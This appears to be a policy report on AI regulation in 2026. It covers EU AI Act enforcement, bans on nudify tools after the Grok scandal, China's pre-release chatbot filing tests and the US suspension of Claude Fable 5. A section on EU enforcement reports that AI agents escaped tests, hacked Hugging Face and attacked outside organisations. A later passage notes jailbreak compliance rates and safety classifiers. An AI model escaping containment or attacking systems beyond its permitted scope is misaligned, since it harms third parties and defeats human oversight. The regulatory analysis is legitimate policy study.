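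4. *Fines.* Article 101 sets a maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking its duties, ignoring a request, refusing access or failing to carry out a measure.

The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Testers may ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what is being tested, which should make it harder to prepare a model for the tests. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

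The regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. This power is the nearest thing in European law to an emergency stop for a frontier model. It might not survive a legal challenge, because the Commission adopted the regulation under clauses about evaluations and fining procedures, and a company could argue that these do not authorise a sales ban.

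The Commission ultimately has to rely on fines to enforce these orders, because it cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, or less than two months of its European sales. A company with a very profitable model might be tempted to pay and keep selling, though it would risk further penalties and the loss of customers who dislike buying from a company that openly defies the law.

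### The record so far

The Commission sent its first requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, since his firm represents developers. The Mondaq article describes two sets of letters. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, with questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

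Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. After these disclosures, on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their house in order. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his warning that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself.

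In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

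So the Commission has publicly used only the first of its four powers. It has announced no compulsory evaluation, restriction, recall or fine. Four months is too short to call that a failure, since European competition cases often take years.

The two cases will probably depend on whether the Act applies. It exempts research and testing before a developer places a model on the market, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's experiments. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the European market.

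The lawyers' reading of the exemption is plainer, because a hacking attack is not a sale. But Article 55 gives the Commission a good argument, since it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. A company that already sells a model in Europe would also find it hard to claim the exemption for later tests of that model. If the courts side with the lawyers, the Act will have a large gap for models that companies use only internally.

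Staffing is another limit. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people at the office worked on AI safety. They can call on the scientific panel, but they oversee several of the richest companies in the world.

### Paying for harm

People harmed by AI products must seek compensation under laws other than the AI Act, including the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including programs that people use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

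Suppose a software update makes a robot lawnmower worse at recognising children, and the mower injures a boy. His parents must show that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker is responsible for the update as well as the original machine. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses or if it broke a safety rule meant to prevent such injuries. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the parents may have to show only that a defect was likely.

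The directive offers less help with the harms that people most often associate with frontier models. It compensates individuals for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property or data. Hugging Face could not use it against OpenAI, because companies cannot claim. A rejected job applicant could not use it either, because it does not cover discrimination. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a defect in software or just wrong information, which the directive does not treat as a product. A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that AI companies seem likely to try. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other AI claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

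### Too expensive, or too weak?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Union to pause the Act for two years, complaining that unclear and overlapping rules would hold Europe back. The burden depends heavily on the company. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000–7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification might add another €3,000–7,500. Together these come to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value.

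Critics at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 to comply. The researchers whose work supplied the number objected that most of it was the cost of setting up a quality management system, which many firms already have. A medical-device maker with such a system will have little more to pay, but a start-up without one could spend more on paperwork than its only product is worth. Stigler would have expected large firms to mind the law less than small ones.

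The best reply to the cost objection is that the Act gives firms one set of rules for the single market. Without it, the Portuguese firm might have to satisfy several national laws and pay a lawyer for each. The Omnibus also extended some of the relief for small businesses to slightly larger ones. But a full account of the costs would include the products that companies never launch in Europe, the same hidden loss that Peltzman tried to measure for medicines. Firms that prepared early for August 2026 also have reason to resent the late change of dates, which comes close to the shifting of rules that Yarrow warned about.

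Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights and Amnesty International make the opposite complaint, that the bans have too many gaps. Police can still use live facial recognition where the Act makes exceptions. The ban on emotion recognition does not cover police or border guards. The Act exempts national security, and European companies may still build systems that are banned in the EU and sell them to governments elsewhere.

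Defenders of the Act reply that a narrow ban is easier to enforce, that member states may pass stricter laws on facial recognition, and that many practices that Article 5 does not ban are high-risk and so face other controls. For example, police who search recorded footage for a suspect will generally need approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours. This rule is a serious answer to the charge that the Act simply permits such searches, but the Omnibus postponed it, along with other high-risk duties, until December 2027.

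## AI tools that make sexual images of real people

The Omnibus that postponed those duties also banned AI tools that make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, with effect from 2 December 2026. The EU ban followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok, which three Asian governments had briefly blocked. Britain made it a crime in June to supply tools for faking intimate images. These are the clearest cases so far of governments banning a type of AI product.

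### What the tools do

A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic fake nude. *AI "Nudify" apps are still slipping through Google and Apple's app stores* (Arora, 2026) describes apps that remove the clothes from a picture and apps that put a person's face onto an explicit image. The user needs no skill, only a photograph, which could come from a classmate's Instagram page. *Meta's platforms showed hundreds of "nudify" deepfake ads* (CBS News, 2025) reported that some services charged between $20 and $80 for advanced features.

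In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a watchdog group, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of clothed women to avoid involving real people, and counted 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Using data from the analytics firm AppMagic, it estimated that people had downloaded them more than 700 million times and spent about $117 million on them. The download count overstates the harm, because it includes everyone who downloaded a face-swap app just to appear in a film scene. That spending comes to about 17 cents per download, so most users probably never paid.

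General chatbots can also make these images. According to Storyboard18's *Apple and Google App stores still host dozens of AI nudify apps*, Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, and about 22,000 images involving children. These figures are close to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that classified a random sample of Grok's images and scaled up the result. The figure for children is less certain because such images made up less than 1 per cent of the total, so few would appear in a sample. "Sexualised" images include pictures of people in underwear as well as nudity.

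### Grok is blocked, then restored

Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and is built into his social network X, gained the ability to edit pictures in late December 2025. Users then flooded X with sexualised fakes of women and girls, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification, but key challenges remain* describes. They could make and share the images in the same place, whereas someone who uses a separate nudify app has to find somewhere to post the result.

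Indonesia announced a temporary block of Grok on 10 January 2026 (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*), and Malaysia followed a day later. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Philippines soon joined them, using its existing child-protection and cybercrime laws.

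None of the blocks on Grok lasted more than about three weeks. *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* (Delumen, 2026) reports that the Philippines lifted its block in less than a week. Malaysia's lasted nearly two weeks and Indonesia's about three, going by the dates in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). All three governments restored access after xAI or X promised changes. The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* quotes xAI's promise to the Philippines of a local version with "total exclusion of pornographic content". Indonesian officials said they would keep checking Grok and could suspend it again.

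The blocks worked well as a bargaining tool, since they cut xAI off from three countries and won promises within weeks. But they did nothing about images already in circulation, and a determined user could get around them with a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from.

Richer countries mostly opened investigations. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, began one into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. In late January the European Commission opened its own under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which makes users easier to trace but doesn't remove the feature. X also said that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. But in early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes did this, even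 when told that the person had not consented.

### Four things a law can ban

Suppose a schoolboy finds a nudify app in an app store, uploads a classmate's photograph and posts the result in a group chat. A law could punish him for making or sharing the image. It could also punish the developer who sold him the app, or require the store to remove it.

| Target | Example | Who must obey | Main weakness |
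|---|---|---|---|
| Making the image | Britain's offence of creating or requesting one | The user | Police rarely learn of an image that stays on a phone |
| Sharing it | The American Take It Down Act | The user and the platform | The victim has already suffered some harm |
| Supplying the tool | The British and EU bans of 2026 | The developer or seller | Many sellers are abroad or anonymous |
| Access to the tool | The blocks on Grok | Internet providers and app stores | Users can find another route |

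The United States has concentrated on the sharing of these images. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice. President Trump signed the Act in May 2025, and platforms had a year to set up a removal procedure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The Act does not target the tools that make the images, as CBS News pointed out.

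The EU also began with sharing, which it classed as a crime in 2024, according to Newswav's *EU agrees to ban AI tools for non-consensual sexualized deepfakes*. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argues for going further, because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly deal with how images spread on platforms. This argument is strong because a whole school can see a picture in much less than 48 hours, and the pupils will still remember it after it is removed.

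Britain now has laws against all four. Its offence of creating a fake intimate image without consent took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. The law firm Kangs Solicitors explains that asking for such an image is enough to break the law, even if nobody makes it. The new Crime and Policing Act requires platforms to take down real or fake intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

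### The British offence

The ban on tools is in the same statute, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and took effect on 29 June. A prosecution has three stages:

1. The prosecutor proves that the defendant made, adapted, supplied or offered to supply a "thing", which can be a program, a file or an online service.
2. The prosecutor proves that a reasonable person would think the defendant did so for use in creating fake intimate images.
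3. The defendant can still escape conviction by proving that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it on someone who had not consented.

The maximum sentence is three years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director who agreed to it is guilty too. An internet provider that only carries the data commits no offence. A provider that stores a user's file is not liable if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out.

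The prosecutor does not have to prove that the developer meant any harm. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), defends this by arguing that it is fair to make developers prove what precautions they took, because they know best what those were. That is reasonable for a company that records its tests and filters, but harder on a hobbyist who published some code and kept no records.

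The reasonable-person test does not cover ordinary photo editors, although skilled users have long been able to fake nudes with them. It is less clear whether the test covers a general chatbot that can also make fake nudes. The Act also lets ministers bring AI chatbots under Britain's online-safety law by regulation, which gives the government a second way to deal with such chatbots.

### The EU ban

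The European ban came directly out of the Grok scandal. Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain the ban, and that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each added a version in March 2026. A month earlier, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* that France, Spain, Ireland and Slovenia were among the states backing a ban. The ban began to apply less than a year after Grok gained its editing function.

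The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), forbids a company to supply an AI system in two situations. One is where the system's purpose is to make the banned images. The other covers general tools such as Grok, and has three parts:

- the system's design or capabilities make the images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- users can get them without significant technical modification;
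- the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the images and to correct misuse that it sees or hears about.

Safeguards can include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. They are acceptable under the regulation's preamble if they match the state of the art and either prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. How much reduction is sufficient matters because, if people make a million attempts a day, a filter that stops 99.9 per cent of them still lets through 1,000 images a day. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

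The ban on intimate images of adults applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons, invented people or medical images the patient has agreed to. Doctors may also use medical images in an emergency when the patient cannot consent. Anyone may brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background if the edit does not expose more of the body. A company can sell a tool for making consensual nudes, but it must give users a reliable way to collect and prove consent. The separate ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent, though police work and safety testing can be lawful.

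The rules have two gaps. They cover only pictures that show intimate parts or sexual activity, so a tool that only puts a real woman in a bikini stays legal, although many users asked Grok for that. The AI Act's rules for users also don't apply to private, non-professional activity, so a schoolboy who uses such a tool privately would fall under national criminal law instead.

The rule on general tools is a useful precedent for frontier AI. Legislators banned a product because of what ordinary users can get it to do, unless its maker has adequate safeguards. They could write a similar rule about instructions for making a dangerous virus, but it would be much harder to enforce. An inspector can type a request into an image tool ten times and see whether it produces a nude, whereas checking whether instructions for a virus would work takes specialists and perhaps a laboratory.

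### How sellers come back

The government bans are too new to judge. The best evidence comes from Apple, Google and Meta, whose own rules already forbade these apps or advertisements for them.

In 2024, Context's *Deepfake porn tools bypass safeguards to hide in Apple app store* found four apps that looked like harmless photo editors in Apple's store but advertised on Facebook and Instagram as a way to "delete" women's clothes. Apple removed them when Context asked about them. After TTP's count of January 2026, Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps. TTP looked again that spring, and after its follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, found more, Apple removed 15 and Google seven. In both stores, about 40 per cent of the top results for words such as "nudify" could undress women, according to eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads*. The 483 million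 downloads are well below January's 700 million, but the market may not have shrunk, because the two counts cover different sets of apps.

Advertisers return too. Meta announced a crackdown in June 2025, but the American Sunlight Project's *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown* reports that the group and the news outlet Indicator found more than 4,000 nudify ads that had run since then. European law requires Meta to show who paid for an ad, but Meta had accepted names such as "AB" and "111". In 2026, Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the ads it counted promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. A company could catch most of these repeat offenders by checking new ads against a list of those already reported, so this looks more like weak effort than an impossible task.

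A network that came to light in November 2026 was much harder to catch. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes an investigation by *Wired* and the research group AI Forensics, which found more than 400 apps and websites posing as harmless products such as pet-photo editors and language tutors. The apps changed after Apple reviewed them. One way to reveal the hidden tool was to install an app through an ad for deepfakes, so a reviewer who downloaded it normally might see only the harmless features. According to ETV Bharat's *Over 400 Hidden DeepFake Apps Bypass Apple And Google Safety Checks* (2026), Meta had reportedly banned a company linked to the network from advertising in 2025.

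At one point the network was registering about 30 new websites a week. If officials took four weeks to find and close each one, about 120 would be running at any time, compared with about nine if they took two days. Enforcement against sellers like these therefore depends more on how quickly officials close sites than on how many they close.

Hiding an app's purpose from reviewers also seems to limit sales, because it hides that purpose from most customers too. Researchers found 27 of the network's apps on Google Play with about 350,000 downloads in total, an average of 13,000 each, while the apps in TTP's January count averaged nearly seven million. Many of the apps in TTP's count were older and also had innocent uses, which explains some of the difference.

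These bans can be partly enforced. Sellers can replace an app in days, but they still need app stores, advertisements and a way to take payment, and officials can put pressure on the firms that provide these. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on the day the EU ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 popular nudify websites in 2024, and within a year several of the sites had gone offline or shut out Californians. In 2026 the city moved to force Apple and Google to remove dozens of apps.

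Lithuania's regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully settled how national authorities and the AI Office would divide this work (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

Pressure on app stores and advertisers does not affect people who run open-weight image models on their own computers. The EU regulation allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how a developer released its system. British prosecutors can charge someone who adapts an open model to make fake nudes and publishes the adapted model, but they cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded. The ban is still useful, because a schoolboy who would tap an ad for such a tool may not bother to set up a model himself.

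### Lawful images

The other main objection is that a ban on tools also stops people from making lawful images. This objection is stronger against the British law than against the EU's ban, which is narrower because it has exceptions for consent and unrealistic images. Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt, the ministers responsible for the British law, wrote in a letter that the offence covers every intimate-image generator, whether or not people use it with consent (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). A couple who make fake nudes of themselves break no law, but a company that sells them the tool must be ready to prove that it took all reasonable steps against misuse. The United States would find either ban harder to adopt, because its constitution protects speech more strongly.

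Defenders of these laws can fairly reply that few people need a tool that undresses real people in photographs, and that a company that checks consent has a way to stay legal in both Britain and the EU. The laws may do more harm to general image tools. A developer facing a prison sentence or one of the AI Act's heaviest fines could decide to block all nudity, including drawings a nurse needs for a breast cancer leaflet.

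## China: registration before a chatbot is offered to the public

In China, a company usually has to test a chatbot or an image generator, send the results to the government and wait for a filing number before offering it to the public. In Britain and the EU, companies can release one without asking an official first. The Chinese procedure resembles drug approval, but the tests mainly cover different dangers from those that worry advocates of an FDA for AI.

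### Who has to file

Seven government bodies issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. All these services must follow rules on content, privacy and copyright, but only those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also go through a security assessment and file with the regulator. Officials had already used that phrase in rules for forums, blogs and live streaming, and it easily fits a chatbot that will discuss any topic.

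The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship and has an office in every province. Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and built a general chatbot on it. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The company checks its training data, model and safeguards against an official standard. It can do this itself or hire an outside assessor.
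2. It submits a report to the provincial office, where officials may question the chatbot themselves.
3. If the provincial and national officials are satisfied, the national office completes the filing and adds the service to a public list.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number in its app.
5. Officials can inspect the service later and order corrections. They can suspend it if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

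A second company that builds a travel planner on the same model only has to register with the local office, because the model has already been through the procedure.

Registration is formally a filing, not a licence, and the Measures cover permits in a separate article, but in practice it can work like a veto. Baidu, China's main search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. A law-firm article on Mondaq calls the assessment "a pivotal step" in bringing a product to market.

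The Measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer could therefore use even the most capable model in the country internally without filing anything. This exemption is explicit, while lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

The rules also apply to foreign services. If one breaks them, the Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which would normally mean blocking it. China has filtered foreign websites for more than two decades, so it already had much of the capacity to enforce these rules when it wrote them.

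### How the test works

The first detailed version of the test came out in February 2024, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard replaced that version in November 2025 and kept nearly all its figures. The new standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to manage filings, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it.

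CSET's translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences, such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

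The company writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000 to see whether the chatbot produces any of the 31 risks, with at least 50 on each of the political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the others. It needs another 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and it has to update the questions every month. Assessors then take samples:

| What they check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
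|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

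The company also may not use any data from a website or other source if more than 5 per cent of the material there is "illegal and unhealthy".

The questions that a chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China, and has to teach it which answers are acceptable.

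But the pass marks apply to overall scores, so a chatbot can fail badly on one risk and still pass. Suppose a company writes the minimum 2,000 questions, and 50 of them are about terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of these. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to all 25 and makes no other mistakes, it scores 97.5 per cent. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions are about terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and a chatbot that answers all 12 but refuses the rest still scores 96 per cent. An official who read the answers might well object, but could not detect the problem from the score alone.

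The standard encourages companies to train their models for the test by using a bank of risky questions to improve them and then testing them again. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped to draft the standard, along with universities and a police research institute. The companies know the technology but, as George Stigler would have pointed out, they were also helping to write the entry test for their future competitors.

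### What the register shows

According to the latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps had registered locally by 31 October 2026. Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, according to 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so filings had grown by 26 per cent and registrations by 60 per cent. Local offices also keep their own lists, and TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) reports that Shanghai's had reached 211 by early August.

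These figures do not count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They also include only successful applicants, so they don't show how many companies the regulator turned away, how many gave up or how long the rest waited.

In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company that had failed its first review for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed the second time, after a process that took months. Apple removed many ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store about two weeks before the Measures took effect. These cases show that companies sometimes fail and that the wait can be long, but they are too few to establish how strict the system is.

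Registration has not stopped the industry from growing. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) cites official figures of more than 700 million users in June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier, and 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields. This is good evidence against the claim that any check before release would kill an AI industry, but weaker evidence that the check did the industry little harm. Chinese companies were also protected from ChatGPT and other American rivals, and a start-up that gave up during the review would not appear in these figures. There is also little earlier data to compare them with, because China introduced its rules less than nine months after ChatGPT came out, whereas Peltzman had data from before the American drug law changed.

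### Censorship and catastrophe

Researchers disagree about how much other countries can learn from this system. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, accepted that control of information was a central goal of the rules. But he thought they deserved careful study because officials were building tools they could use again, such as registers and technical tests. A government that already receives test results from hundreds of services could indeed add questions about computer viruses much faster than one that had to set up a regulator first.

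CSET is more sceptical. Its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) argues that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET doubts that companies rushing out new models will follow the standards closely, and complains that the body that sets them has become less open. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese AI rules are friendlier to industry than they look, and that this could eventually lead to serious accidents.

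The test partly supports both critics. The 2024 version directed companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. An answer that explained how to make a nerve agent could still fail under a broader heading, such as endangering someone's health, but companies don't have to ask their chatbots how to make one. The standard also doesn't test what a model can do when it acts on its own. The committee behind the 2024 test has published a separate safety framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding.

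In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and it tested downloaded weights, without the filters that a company adds to its own chatbot. The result is also more than a year old. Still, it is consistent with the design of the Chinese test, which checks a service that ordinary people use and largely ignores what a determined person could do with the underlying model.

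### Chatbots that act like companions

On 15 July 2026 China added rules for "human-like" AI. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking "to provide sustained emotional interaction" (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). The rules apply to a virtual girlfriend but not to a customer-service bot or homework helper, unless it also provides that kind of interaction.

Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Companies must also warn people about excessive use, step in when someone seems addicted and keep sensitive conversations out of their training data, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*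 (2026) adds that companies must submit a separate safety assessment for companion services to the provincial office before launch and again when a service reaches certain numbers of users.

Three of the biggest chatbots dropped their custom characters:

- Tencent's Yuanbao removed the feature in June.
- Alibaba's Qwen switched off human-like and user-made characters on 10 July, and its other custom agents five days later. Users lost access to their old conversations.
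- ByteDance's Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, closed its version on 15 July. Users could still see their data in the app until 15 October.

Some of the notices use "agents" to mean characters for role-play, language practice and writing, not programs that shop or book travel on their own, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026).

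The rules did not require companies to take all of this away from adults. Doubao attributed the change to "product function adjustments", and The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that it sent users to a separate companion app. The companies probably found it easier to remove the feature than to check every user's age and police characters that users had written. That would explain why the removal covered a made-up tutor that a student used to practise English as well as virtual boyfriends. Companion services remain legal, and the official notice for September and October lists one new human-like service among its 133 filings.

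The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, welcome the rules as an important basis for regulation but find their definitions imprecise. They want the law to separate the duties of companies that run a companion service from those of companies that supply it indirectly. They would also consider users' mental health when deciding who needs special protection. A lonely adult with severe depression may well be at greater risk than a mentally healthy seventeen-year-old.

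### Reports of export limits

All these rules concern what people in China can use. Press reports in 2026 said the Chinese government was also considering limits on exporting the country's best models. The reports described deliberations, which may not lead to a rule.

Export law could support such limits, but the Interim Measures could not, because they apply only to services for the public in mainland China. In 2020 the government put recommendation algorithms like TikTok's on a list of technologies that companies need a licence to export, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. It could add the weights of advanced models to that list. A licence requirement might stop a company from selling a new model to a foreign customer or publishing its weights, but the government could not recall the Chinese open-weight models that people abroad have already downloaded. The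 requirement's purpose might also have little to do with safety, since a government can restrict exports simply to keep a valuable technology away from its rivals.

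## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, its newest model. Within hours nobody could use it, including Americans, and it stayed offline for nearly three weeks. The episode shows that a government can remove a hosted AI product very quickly. The record is weaker on whether officials had the legal power to do so, acted on good evidence or achieved good results.

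### A voluntary review

The government already had a plan for models like Fable. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a preview version found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A criminal who finds such a flaw before a hospital's staff find and repair it can use it to break into the hospital's systems.

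On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It asked agencies to design a voluntary review with three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test, whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
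2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the operators of power grids and banks, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences first.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for releasing AI models. Earlier drafts went further. Trump had abandoned a draft with a 90-day review window, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory. Just Security pointed out that a compulsory review would have needed statutory authority, and that the order invoked no statute.

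Agencies had until 1 August to write the test and the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So there was no official test or threshold when Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June. Before the launch, the company had let the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in all.

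### Shutdown and return

Anthropic released two models that day, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, came with strict *classifiers*. These are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners who defend computer systems.

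At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, notes that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

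Under the order, Americans could still use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered people inside the United States, such as a Brazilian student on a visa, though not a Brazilian with permanent residence. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

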